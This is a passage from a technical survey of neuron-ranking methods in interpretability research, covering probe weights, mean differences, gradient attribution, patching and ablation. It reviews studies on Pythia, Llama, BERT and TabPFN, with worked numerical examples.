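| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −18.9 |

Ranking the neurons by mean difference gives the order B, A, C. This order shows which activation shifts most, in the model's own units, when the property is present. Someone who wants to imitate the property by editing activations needs those units. But B's shift of 2 is tiny compared with its usual variation.

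The standardised difference ranks the neurons in the order A, B, C, according to how well each distinguishes the classes by itself. The best classifier is right 84% of the time with A alone, 54% with B and 50% with C.

Ranking the neurons by absolute discriminant weight gives A, C, B. Each weight measures how much one unit of that neuron's activation counts in the best linear readout of all three neurons. C is useless by itself, but adding it to A raises accuracy from 84% to 99%, while adding B to A gains only about a tenth of a percentage point. Standardising the activations changes the weights to 10.5 for A, −9.5 for C and 0.2 for B but keeps the same order, so units don't explain why this order differs from the previous one. The greedy Gaussian method would also choose A, then C, then B.

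### The comparison on Pythia models

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues tested how well several of these scores select feed-forward neurons for small probes. For each feature and layer in their Pythia models, they selected $k$ neurons with each method, trained a new logistic probe on those neurons and measured its F1 score on test data. The table shows F1 scores averaged over models and features, using the best layer for each combination.

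| Selection method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.29 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.30 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 probe weights | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |
| Random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.26 |

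With a single neuron, the L1 probe does slightly worse than the other methods, which makes sense because its weights describe what a neuron contributes alongside others. From three neurons on, it does better than the scores that treat neurons separately, perhaps because it avoids picking neurons that nearly duplicate each other. However, these gaps are small, and computing the mean differences adds only about 0.04 seconds to the 0.26 seconds that random selection takes without scoring anything, compared with 7.5 seconds for the L1 probe.

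The comparison favors the mean difference more than it appears to, because Gurnee and colleagues applied their mean-difference filter before every method. Even the L1 probe could use only 1,024 of the 2,048 to 16,384 neurons in a layer. A neuron that cancels a distractor has a mean difference near zero and would rarely pass the filter. The results therefore show that elaborate methods add little once the candidates have been selected by mean difference, but not how many useful neurons the filter left out.

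*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) repeated the test on data with correlated concepts and found the opposite pattern. The L1 probe was better for small sets, and the mean difference generally overtook it between 5 and 10 neurons. This may be because a correlated concept also shifts the averages, so the neurons with the largest mean differences may belong to the wrong concept. Neither result reliably predicts which method will work better on new data.

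Gurnee and colleagues suggest the mean difference for experiments that must be fast, adaptive thresholding for comparing many values of $k$, and optimal sparse probing for anyone who needs a guarantee.

### NeuroActiSep and the random control

Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, use a variant of the mean difference to predict whether a language model is about to give a false answer. They tested Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, whose feed-forward neurons are gated. Each neuron computes $z_j=\phi(g_j)\,u_j$, where $g_j$ and $u_j$ are two different linear functions of the hidden state. The score is

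$$R_j=\left|\overline{(z_j-g_j)}_{\text{false}}-\overline{(z_j-g_j)}_{\text{true}}\right|\,\lVert w^{\text{out}}_j\rVert$$

where the bars are averages over questions that the model went on to answer falsely or truthfully, and $w^{\text{out}}_j$ is the neuron's vector of output weights. Subtracting $g_j$ isolates what the neuron's nonlinear step changes, and the last factor accounts for how strongly the neuron writes to the hidden state.

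The subtraction makes a neuron's score depend on how its weights are scaled. If we double the weights that produce $u_j$ and halve the output weights, the model computes the same function, but the score changes because $z_j$ doubles while $g_j$ stays the same. The researchers also tried subtracting $u_j$ or $g_ju_j$, which both avoid this problem. Subtracting $u_j$ predicted false answers about as well as the original subtraction, with an AUROC of 0.822 compared with 0.825 on Mistral.

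Derogar Odolou and colleagues computed the scores on 8,000 factual prompts per model, at the last token before the answer. They selected as many neurons as the hidden state has dimensions and trained a linear probe on them. The table compares this probe's AUROC with those of probes trained on three control sets of the same size.

| Neurons in the probe | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
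| Highest scores | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Lowest scores | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |
| High variance, low scores | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Random (average of 50 draws) | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |

The lowest-scoring neurons are almost useless, but perhaps only because their activations hardly vary. The second control therefore uses neurons whose activations vary more than the median but whose scores are below the median. These neurons do better but remain far behind the selected ones. However, random neurons do slightly better than the selected ones in all three models, and without this control the score would have looked like a clear success.

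The score therefore identifies uninformative neurons, but the thousands of top-scoring neurons are no better as a group than thousands chosen at random. A likely reason is that the top neurons overlap in what they encode. Most of them came from the later layers, where Derogar Odolou and colleagues suspect that many neurons encode the same information, and scoring each neuron separately doesn't exclude duplicates.

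Selection was more useful for small sets. Derogar Odolou and colleagues took the top 4 to 256 neurons from the same ranking, trained probes on them for two other question sets, and compared these with 250 random sets that had the same number of neurons in each layer. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, the selected neurons beat the random average for every model and size, with the largest margins for small sets. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, they beat it only up to 64 neurons for Mistral and 128 for Llama, and never for Qwen. The researchers recommend treating the selected neurons as an efficient basis for a compact predictor, since many other neurons carry related information. They did not intervene on the neurons, so the results don't show whether any of them cause false answers.

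### Single-concept neurons in a tabular model

Knauer and Rodner used mutual information to look for neurons that respond to only one concept. They studied TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, and used the diagnostic codes of emergency patients as concepts. They searched the 192 hidden-state dimensions of each of the model's 12 layers, or 2,304 neurons in total.

For each neuron $i$ and concept $c$, they computed $t_{ic}$, the share of all neurons whose mutual information with the concept is at least as high as neuron $i$'s. From this they derived two scores:

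$$\text{surprisal}_{ic}=-\log t_{ic},\qquad \text{selectivity}_{ic}=\frac{\text{surprisal}_{ic}}{\sum_{c'}\text{surprisal}_{ic'}}$$

Selectivity here means how far a neuron favours one concept over the others, not the gap between real and control accuracy. It is 1 if the neuron stands out for only one concept. Surprisal depends only on rank, so the best neuron for any concept gets the maximum of $\log 2304\approx7.74$ (unless it is tied), even if it contains almost no information about that concept.

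They ran the search for four prediction tasks and, for each, picked the pair of neuron and concept with the best balance of the two scores. The most selective neuron picked scored 0.73 for congenital malformations, in the task of predicting transfer to intensive care. The neuron picked for predicting hospitalisation scored 0.62 for transport accidents. These two results were statistically significant, but the other two were not. The significance test assumes that scores are independent across neurons and concepts, which is doubtful for neurons in the same network and for related diagnoses. Knauer and Rodner conclude that some neurons are moderately selective but none responds almost exclusively to one concept.

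They compared their search with two baselines that choose a neuron by probing. One fits a logistic probe to all neurons and selects the neuron with the largest average SHAP value, a measure of how much an input contributes to a prediction. In a linear probe, this is the neuron's weight multiplied by the distance of its activation from the average. The other fits a separate logistic classifier to each neuron, as described above. The search found neurons that were better on surprisal and selectivity taken together than those either baseline chose.

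This is a weak argument against probes. The search covered every neuron-concept pair and optimised the same two scores used in the test, so no baseline could have scored higher. A fairer comparison would use a criterion that none of the methods optimises, such as how much changing the chosen neuron affects the model's predictions.

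## Rankings from gradients and interventions

Gradients and interventions rank neurons by their effect on the model's output, whereas probe weights and mean differences rank them by how much they help to predict a label. Gradients and interventions don't require labels, but the researcher has to choose the prompts and reduce the output to a single number $m$. This is often the log probability of the model's most likely token, or the difference between the logits (scores before conversion to probabilities) of two words, such as "are" and "is". The choice of $m$ affects the ranking. For example, a neuron that raises the logits of "are" and "is" equally may affect the log probability of "are" but doesn't affect the difference.

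### Gradient times activation

The gradient $\partial m/\partial h_j$ is the rate at which the output changes as we nudge the activation of neuron $j$. The simplest gradient score multiplies it by the activation itself:

$$s_j=\left|h_j\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_j}\right|$$

A forward pass gives all the activations and a backward pass, as used in training, gives all the gradients, so two passes are enough to score every neuron on one prompt. The product of a neuron's activation and its gradient estimates how much $m$ would change if we set the neuron to zero, assuming the gradient stays constant as the activation falls to zero.

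Unlike a raw probe weight, this score does not depend on a neuron's units, because the gradient shrinks by the same factor as the activation grows. However, changing the layer's coordinates with an invertible matrix can change the individual scores $h_j\,\partial m/\partial h_j$ considerably, even though it preserves their sum over all neurons.

The main weakness is saturation. Suppose the output is $m=\min(1,\,h_1+h_2)$ and the activations are (2, 0). The sum is already above 1, so a small change to neuron 1 has no effect and its score is zero. But setting neuron 1 to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

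Log probabilities have a similar problem. If the model gives a token probability $p$, the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to every neuron contains the factor $1-p$. All else being equal, scores on a prompt with $p=0.999$ are a hundredth of those on a prompt with $p=0.9$. A ranking based on scores averaged over many prompts will therefore mostly reflect prompts where the model is unsure, although the order of the neurons within each prompt does not change.

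### Integrated gradients and knowledge neurons

Integrated gradients deal with saturation by averaging the gradient along a path. The path starts at a baseline $b$, often zero, and ends at the actual activations:

$$\text{IG}_j=(h_j-b_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_j}\big(b+\alpha(h-b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

In practice, researchers replace the integral with an average over several steps, each of which needs a forward and backward pass. If all neurons move along the path together, their scores add up to $m(h)-m(b)$, the total change in the output. If only neuron $j$ moves, its score is exactly the effect of resetting that neuron to its baseline, which researchers could also measure with one extra forward pass.

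The table compares three scores for the output $\min(1,\,h_1+h_2)$. Each cell gives the scores of neurons 1 and 2.

| Activations | Gradient times activation | Integrated gradients from zero | Fall in output when we zero one neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.5) | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.5 |
| (2, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

All three scores agree below the ceiling. In the last row, either neuron alone can keep the output at 1, so zeroing one has no effect, while integrated gradients divide the attribution between the two.

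The drawback of this method is that the scores depend on the baseline. For example, a model might output the product $h_1h_2$, with both activations at 1.

| Baseline | Score of neuron 1 | Score of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (−1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

Each row correctly divides up the change in output from its own baseline. In the last row there is no change to divide, because the product is 1 at both ends of the path. Some neurons are never near zero when the model runs normally, so a baseline of zero may not be as neutral as it seems.

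The best-known use of integrated gradients on neurons is the search for "knowledge neurons". *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* (Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) credits Dai and colleagues (2022) with coining the term for neurons that hold factual knowledge and with showing that manipulating these neurons could alter that knowledge. It also cites Hase and colleagues (2023), who object that the neurons found by causal tracing, another method of locating facts, often do not match the weights one would have to change to modify the fact.

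Yu and colleagues tested the integrated-gradients approach on three small language models (125 to 560 million parameters) that they had fine-tuned for fact-checking, inference and multiple-choice questions. They set the 100 highest-scoring feed-forward neurons for each prediction to zero and counted how many predictions stayed the same. In seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, at least 94% of predictions stayed the same. For two of the models on fact-checking, only about 68% did, compared with more than 99% when they zeroed 100 random neurons.

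They also zeroed every feed-forward neuron except the highest-scoring one. This preserved 65 to 89% of predictions, but keeping one random neuron instead preserved about as many. Yu and colleagues conclude that much of the models' knowledge lies outside the feed-forward neurons. This conclusion fits the results, although some predictions would stay the same by chance because there were only a few possible answers.

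### Patching and ablation

An intervention measures the effect of a neuron directly. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", and records the activations. The researcher then runs the first prompt again with the activation of neuron $j$ replaced by its value from the second, and measures the change in output:

$$\Delta_j=m\big(h_j\leftarrow h_j^{\text{alt}}\big)-m(h)$$

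In this example, $m$ could be the logit of 101 minus the logit of 102. Neurons with the same activation on both prompts score zero, so the choice of prompts determines which neurons can get a nonzero score. With this pair, a neuron that only detects that the text contains a sum would score zero.

The result is exact for that pair of prompts, but each neuron needs its own run. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, so a complete ranking takes that many runs for each pair. Attribution patching replaces them with an estimate from a single gradient:

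$$\Delta_j\approx\left(h_j^{\text{alt}}-h_j\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_j}$$

Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many neurons there are. When the replacement value is zero, its estimate is the same as gradient times activation, apart from the sign.

Because the estimate assumes a constant slope, it can understate or overstate the size of an effect. With the output $\min(1,\,h_1+h_2)$, changing the activations from (2, 0) to (0, 0) lowers the output by 1, but the estimate is 0. Reversing the change raises the output by 1, but the estimate is 2. Estimates for single neurons also may not sum to the effect of changing those neurons together. If the output is $h_1h_2$ and both activations go from 1 to −1, the estimate for each neuron is −2, which is exact for changing that neuron alone. Changing both leaves the output unchanged, but the two estimates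 sum to −4.

Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with a constant, usually zero or the neuron's average, so it doesn't require a second prompt. But the model may never produce that constant on its own. A neuron whose activation is always 1 or −1 might have an average of 0, a value that the later layers never received in training. If ablating the neuron changes the output, the cause may be the unusual value rather than the loss of information. Patching reduces this problem by using values from real runs, but a patched activation may still form an unusual combination with the unpatched ones.

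### How good the first-order estimate is

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, combined the estimate that takes little compute with the exact measurement. They studied simple arithmetic in three Llama models, with each problem written in symbols, in words and as Python code. In Llama 3 8B, a linear probe on the hidden state first predicted the answer with more than 50% accuracy at layer 19, whatever the format. Partly for this reason, they searched for neurons only in layer 16 and above, and they used interventions to choose the neurons within those layers.

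The ranking used 100 problems that the model had answered correctly for each format and type of sum. Attribution patching selected the top 2,000 of the 14,336 feed-forward neurons in each layer, activation patching re-ranked them, and the later analyses used the top 200. The shortlist reduces the number of activation patching measurements from 23 million to about 3.2 million for each format and type of sum.

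Their score for both stages was

$$\text{IE}=\frac12\left(\frac{\delta(r')}{P(r')}-\frac{\delta(r)}{P^*(r)}\right),\qquad \delta=P^*-P$$

where $r$ is the right answer, $r'$ is the answer to the alternative problem, and $P$ and $P^*$ are the model's probabilities before and after the patch. The score uses relative changes, so unlikely answers can dominate it. If a patch lowers the right answer from 90% to 80% and raises the other from 1% to 5%, the score is 2.06, and 2 of that comes from an answer that the model still considers improbable.

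Naganna and colleagues say that the two-stage procedure preserves the ranking quality of exact patching. But the procedure cannot recover a neuron that the estimate wrongly excludes from the top 2,000, and saturation could cause such errors.

Neurons that rank highly in all three formats do control the model's answer. Researchers tested this on problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, copying these neurons' activations at the final token from the successful run into the failed one. With lists of about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of errors in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. Because the successful run had already computed the right answer, the experiment shows that these neurons can pass an answer to the output, but it doesn't show that they compute it.

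In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested attribution patching on six much larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, they took the 0.1% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores and replaced their activations with values from alternative inputs while the model did a different task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% if the other task was in the same domain and by 2.5% if it was not. Setting the neurons to zero or to their averages gave similar results.

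The estimate therefore finds groups of neurons that matter much more for some tasks than for others. Han and colleagues altered each group as a whole, so their experiment provides less evidence about whether the neurons within a group are ranked correctly.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) checked whether ranking by gradient times activation finds individual neurons already known to matter. By learning which subspaces of the activations control the model's answers, earlier researchers had identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that carry out addition, including in questions about hours, months and weekdays. The top 40 neurons in that layer by gradient times activation included 17 of the 28 for plain addition and 14 of the 15 relevant ones for weekdays. A random 40 would include less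 than a tenth of one known neuron on average. The gradient ranking is thus far better than chance and takes less compute than learning subspaces, but for addition it missed 11 of the known neurons.

### Gradient scores against activation scores

Shilov and colleagues also compared gradient scores with scores that use only activations. They wanted to find groups of feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that work together on many prompts, without deciding in advance what the groups should do. For each prompt, they selected the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They then linked neurons that were selected together more often than expected and used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups of at most 128.

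They then tested the groups on new prompts, measuring how far each intervention shifted the model's predicted distribution over next tokens. The measure was KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. A group counted as explaining a prompt if it passed three tests in at least one layer:

- Zeroing the group changed the prediction substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7).
- Zeroing the layer's other feed-forward neurons changed it little (at most 0.2).
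- Zeroing the group along with those other neurons changed it substantially, which shows that the layer mattered in the first place.

A few neurons that score highly on a large share of prompts stayed on in the second and third tests. The table shows the share of about 850,000 prompts that the groups explained for each score used to select neurons.

| Score | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 9.94% |
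| Standardised activation times gradient | 9.04% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation times length of output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation | 2.53% |
| Groups with shuffled members | 2.91% |

The last row is a control that takes the groups found with the best score and swaps neurons between them within each layer, keeping the size of each group and the frequency of each neuron. All three scores that don't use a gradient did slightly worse than this control. A neuron can be highly active on a prompt without contributing much to the prediction.

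The choice of output mattered less. The share of prompts explained fell from 9.94% to 8.88% when the gradient was for the actual next token instead of the model's top prediction, and to 8.74% when it was for the margin between the model's top two tokens.

These results don't show that gradients are better than probes, because the activation scores measure how active a neuron is on one prompt, whereas a probe or a mean difference measures how its activation varies with a label. Work on hallucination neurons also uses the activation multiplied by the length of the output weights, but as the input to a probe rather than as the ranking. The comparison also depends on the clustering, and even the best score left about nine in ten prompts unexplained.

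### Neurons that compensate for one another

Intervening on single neurons can badly underestimate the effect of a group. Shilov and colleagues found a group of six neurons, each in a different layer, that makes the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". On a random sample of prompts ending in "an", zeroing all six produced a median divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. Keeping only these six and four generally active neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, left the prediction nearly intact, with a median divergence of 0.053.

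Shilov and colleagues then tried all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts that the group explains. They zeroed the other neurons in those layers, except the four generally active ones. The strongest neuron is 11888 in layer 14.

| Members of the group that stay on | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| All except neuron 11888 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only neuron 11888 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

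Neuron 11888 alone produces most of the group's effect, but removing it from the full group has hardly any effect because the others compensate. Removing any other single member also has hardly any effect, so a ranking by single-neuron ablation would place all six near the bottom. The last row of the first table shows the same situation, where either of two neurons can keep the output at its ceiling.

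This kind of redundancy varies between groups of neurons. In a group that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A large effect from ablating a single neuron is good evidence that the model uses it, at least if the replacement value is realistic, but a small effect is weak evidence that it doesn't.

### Where probes and gradients disagree

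A probe can give a large weight to a neuron that has no effect on the output. Suppose a neuron is active exactly when the text is French, but no later layer uses it. A probe for French would rank it first, even though its gradient is zero for every output. More realistically, the model may use the neuron for some outputs and not for others. Its gradient could be zero for the choice between "is" and "are" even if it affects which language the model replies in.

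Gradients can also reveal neurons that a linear probe misses. In the product-label example, where two neurons take the values ±1, the probe gives both a weight of zero. If the model's output is $x_1x_2$, the gradient for neuron 1 is $x_2$, and

$$\left|x_1\cdot\frac{\partial(x_1x_2)}{\partial x_1}\right|=|x_1x_2|=1$$

on every example. The same is true of neuron 2, so both get the same clearly non-zero score. The absolute value has to come before any averaging over examples, because $x_1x_2$ is 1 on half of them and −1 on the other half, and the signed scores would average to zero.

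If $h_1=s+d$ and $h_2=d$, the neuron $h_2$ is useful only for cancelling the distractor $d$. Its gradient is −1 if a later layer computes $h_1-h_2$, and 0 if that layer reads only $h_1$. The gradient can therefore help show whether the model itself performs the subtraction, which can't be determined from the probe's weights.

A neuron can also matter to the output without being informative about any particular label. In Llama 3.1 8B, Shilov and colleagues found 17 neurons that were among the top five in their layer on more than 20% of prompts. They removed these neurons from the groups because none is specific to one behaviour. A probe for a narrow property might well give them little weight.

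Studies that directly test how often such disagreements happen in practice, by ranking the neurons of one large language model both by probe weights and by gradients, are hard to find. Antverg and Belinkov compared two probe-based rankings with the mean difference but not with gradients. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) reports rank correlations of −0.43 and −0.58 in Llama 3.1 8B between two attribution scores and a score based on the magnitudes of weights and activations. However, these scores rank rows of the model's weight matrices, and none of them comes from a probe.

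### Scores that pass through the probe

A gradient score only says something about the model if $m$ is an output of the model. Researchers can also compute gradients of a probe's output, but for a linear probe this yields nothing new. The slope of $w\cdot h+b$ with respect to $h_j$ is $w_j$ everywhere, so integrated gradients with the average activations $\bar h$ as the baseline give

$$\text{IG}_j=w_j\left(h_j-\bar h_j\right)$$

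which is the weight times the centred activation. If we average the absolute value over many examples, we get $|w_j|$ times the neuron's typical distance from its mean. For normally distributed activations, that distance is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the order is the same as when we sort by $s_j|w_j|$, the standardised version of the weight ranking. Such a score has all the weaknesses of the probe.

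The same applies to interventions that only a probe reads. If we replace the activations of a set $S$ of neurons with those from another example, the donor, the probe's log-odds change by

$$\sum_{j\in S}w_j\left(h_j^{\text{donor}}-h_j\right)$$

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* uses this design to test neurons selected by a sparse probe. The probe distinguishes human from AI-written text using the hidden states at a special token that BERT places before every text. BERT's 12 layers have 768 dimensions each, which gives 9,216 neurons to rank. The study covers six text generators, including GPT-4 and GPT-2, with 7,500 texts for each, half of them written by humans. For every generator, it trains an L1 probe 15 times on different parts of the data and selects the neurons with non-zero weights, between 53 and 92 each time.

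The selected sets were quite stable between runs on the same generator, with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.67 to 0.76, compared with less than 0.01 for random sets. However, the runs share most of their training texts, and the penalty strength and number of texts were chosen to make the overlap high. Between generators, the neurons selected in at least 12 of the 15 runs overlapped by only 0.07 on average, so most of them seem to reflect a particular generator's style rather than AI-written text in general.

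The study then patches the selected neurons, replacing their activations on a human-written text with those on an AI-written text of the same kind, such as another news story. A second probe, with an L2 penalty and all 9,216 neurons as input, classifies the result. Across the six generators, patching changed the classification from human to AI in 1.07 to 8.15% of cases, 10 to 16 times as often as patching the same number of random neurons. Patching in the opposite direction changed it from AI to human in 0.65 to 5.74% of cases, 7 to 12 times the random rate. These percentages are low partly because each patch changes at most 1% of the probe's inputs.

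Setting the selected neurons to their averages had much less effect, reducing the second probe's accuracy by 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points for five of the generators and by 1.06 points for the sixth, Cohere. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since thousands of other neurons carry related information. That is plausible, but some of the difference follows from the formula above. Human and AI-written texts are equally common in the data, so a neuron's overall average lies halfway between its averages for the two classes. Setting neurons to their averages therefore shifts the probe's log-odds half as far, on average, as patching does.

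The patching results show that the second probe relies on neurons that another probe selected using the same training data. The paper presents this as evidence that the neurons are causally relevant, which is true for a detector made up of BERT and the second probe. The results don't show that BERT uses the neurons, because the edited activations go directly to the probe and never reach a later layer of BERT. To test that, a researcher would have to edit the activations while BERT is running and measure the effect on BERT's own output, such as its prediction of a missing word.

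## How far the rankings agree on BERT and similar models

Two studies, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) and Fan et al. (2023), have systematically compared several neuron rankings on the same models and data. Both mainly used models the size of BERT base, which are very small by current standards, so the results may not carry over to larger ones.

### Overlap and chance

Suppose two methods each select 100 of a layer's 768 neurons. If both chose at random, each neuron would have a chance of 100/768 of landing in either set, so the expected number in both sets is

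$$768\left(\frac{100}{768}\right)^2=\frac{100^2}{768}\approx 13.0$$

About 95% of such random pairs share between 7 and 19 neurons. Three random sets have $100^3/768^2\approx1.7$ neurons in common.

Chance overlap also depends on the size of the sets. Two random top-10 sets share 1.3% of their neurons on average, and two random top-100 sets share 13%. An overlap of 10% is therefore far above chance for sets of 10 and slightly below it for sets of 100.

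Some figures give the share of neurons that two sets have in common, while others give the Jaccard overlap. If two sets of $k$ neurons share a fraction $p$, then $pk$ neurons are in both and $(2-p)k$ are in at least one, so

$$\text{Jaccard overlap}=\frac{p}{2-p}$$

The same agreement can look much stronger or weaker depending on the measure. Sets that share half their neurons have a Jaccard overlap of 0.33, and sets that share 66% have an overlap of about 0.49.

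### Three rankings of the same neurons

Antverg and Belinkov compared the weight ranking of an elastic-net probe, the greedy Gaussian ranking and the mean-difference ranking. Their data covered nine languages and 13 grammatical attributes, such as tense, number and gender. They used layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT, which gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer (not every language has every attribute). They repeated the comparison on XLM-R, another multilingual model.

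In all 156 combinations, the three top-100 sets had more neurons in common than the 1.7 expected by chance, though two shared neurons are enough to exceed that figure. The largest overlap was usually between the probe weights and the mean difference. Antverg and Belinkov find this reasonable, because both methods select neurons that separate the classes, whereas the Gaussian method selects neurons by how much they improve its predictions. The Gaussian method's greedy search also tends to skip neurons that nearly duplicate ones already chosen, while a mean-difference ranking keeps them.

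The mean-difference ranking was the most consistent across languages. For number (singular or plural) in layer 7, its top 100 neurons for Spanish and its top 100 for French had 70 in common. The Gaussian sets for different languages rarely overlapped much, which Antverg and Belinkov consider a possible weakness.

The mean difference may be consistent partly because of the scale of the activations. On raw activations, a dimension with extreme values can have a large mean difference for almost any label, so it would appear in many top-100 sets. Scale can't explain everything in multilingual BERT, where some pairs of sets overlapped less than expected by chance. No pair did in XLM-R. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that some XLM-R neurons encode several attributes at once, but a few dimensions with large values could produce the same pattern.

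### Probe quality and ranking quality

To test a ranking, researchers usually train a probe on the top $k$ neurons and treat its accuracy as a measure of the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov point out that earlier studies tested each ranking with the same kind of probe that had produced it. The accuracy then reflects the quality of both the ranking and the probe.

This can mislead, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose methods A and B each consist of a classifier and a ranking, and we test each classifier on the top neurons from each ranking.

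| | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 90% | 92% |
| Classifier B | 80% | 84% |

Both classifiers do better with ranking B than with ranking A. Method A scores higher in the usual comparison, 90% to 84%, only because of its classifier, so its higher score doesn't show that it found better neurons.

Antverg and Belinkov ran this kind of cross-test with two classifiers, one linear and one Gaussian, on sets of up to 150 neurons. They tested each classifier with seven rankings: the three originals, their reverses, and a random one.

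All three ranking methods tend to put informative neurons ahead of uninformative ones. Across the 156 combinations, each classifier was significantly more accurate with a ranking in its original order than with a random ranking, and more accurate with a random ranking than with a reversed one.

In just under half of the combinations, any ranking in its original order beat the random one, even when the two were used with different classifiers. In the others, the choice of classifier could matter more than the choice of ranking. In one group, the Gaussian classifier with a random or even a reversed ranking beat the linear classifier with its own ranking once the sets of neurons were large enough.

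This is possible because low-ranked neurons usually carry some information about the label, as Dalvi and colleagues found when they retrained their probe on the bottom 10%. A flexible classifier can predict the label more accurately from less informative neurons than a rigid one can from more informative neurons. With 150 neurons, the linear classifier has 150 weights and an offset for each value of the label, while the Gaussian classifier estimates 150 averages and 11,325 distinct variances and covariances per value.

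Some of the Gaussian classifier's accuracy probably comes from memorising which word has which label. In every combination, it was less selective than the linear classifier beyond a certain number of neurons, meaning that the gap between its accuracy on real labels and on random labels was smaller. Memorising is especially useful for parts of speech, because a small set of words such as pronouns and determiners makes up a large portion of the examples. Most of the part-of-speech combinations were in the group where the Gaussian classifier won with poor rankings. A classifier can memorise words using any neurons that distinguish one word from another, and these need not be the neurons that encode grammar.

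In the remaining group, the Gaussian classifier's accuracy levelled off early and sometimes fell as it received more neurons, in some cases below that of always guessing the most common label. The linear classifier did better with a random or reversed ranking than the Gaussian classifier did with its own. Antverg and Belinkov's explanation is that, for some attributes, few or no informative neurons have normally distributed activations.

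A fair comparison of rankings uses the same classifier for each. With small sets of neurons, the linear classifier did better using the Gaussian ranking than using its own, which fits the earlier point that the weights of a full probe are a poor guide to small sets. With larger sets, it did better using its own ranking. The Gaussian ranking's greedy search considers a shrinking share of the possible sets as it goes on, and it may miss informative neurons whose activations are not normally distributed. The mean-difference ranking did decently but was usually worse than the other two.

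Gurnee and colleagues say that optimal sparse probing addresses this criticism "at least partially". If an algorithm proves that no other set of $k$ neurons gives a lower loss, nobody can blame a poor result on the choice of neurons. They also trained the same type of logistic probe on the neurons each method selected, so that differences in accuracy could not come from different classifiers.

Their answer is partial because the proof covers one kind of linear probe and 50 candidate neurons per layer. A different classifier might have a different best set of neurons. An optimal probe also doesn't show whether the model uses the neurons the probe selects, which is Antverg and Belinkov's other criticism of the usual tests.

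### Changing the selected neurons

To find out which neurons the model uses, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked neurons for every word with the attribute in a sentence, then ran the remaining layers as normal. They did not hide any words, so the model had to reproduce words already in its input. Their test therefore shows how the later layers use these neurons to reconstruct a word, which may differ from how the model predicts a missing one.

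They first set neurons to zero, which had surprisingly little effect. In most combinations, they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without increasing the number of errors. After they zeroed 600 to 700, the model made many errors, but most of its outputs were meaningless punctuation. Zeroing showed no clear difference between the rankings, and sometimes neurons from the bottom of a ranking did better than those from the top.

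They then tried shifting the neurons toward another value of the attribute, for example from present to past tense:

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j+\alpha_j\left(q_j(z')-q_j(z)\right)$$

As before, $q_j$ is the neuron's average activation for a value of the attribute, where $z$ is the current value and $z'$ is the new one. The factor $\alpha_j$ falls from 8 for the highest-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest-ranked. Antverg and Belinkov used separate data to choose the maximum of 8, as a compromise between changing the attribute often and causing few other errors.

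A successful shift should change only the attribute. They therefore measured the share of all predictions that had the correct lemma but the wrong value. The lemma is a word's dictionary form. If the original word is "makes" and the intervention targets tense, "made" counts as a success, but "make" and "prepared" don't. They used spaCy, a language-processing library, to find the lemma and grammatical value of each predicted word, which limited the test to English, Spanish and French.

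For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences produced the correct lemma with the wrong gender in 37% of predictions. Zeroing the same 50 neurons never had this effect and changed only 1% of the predicted words.

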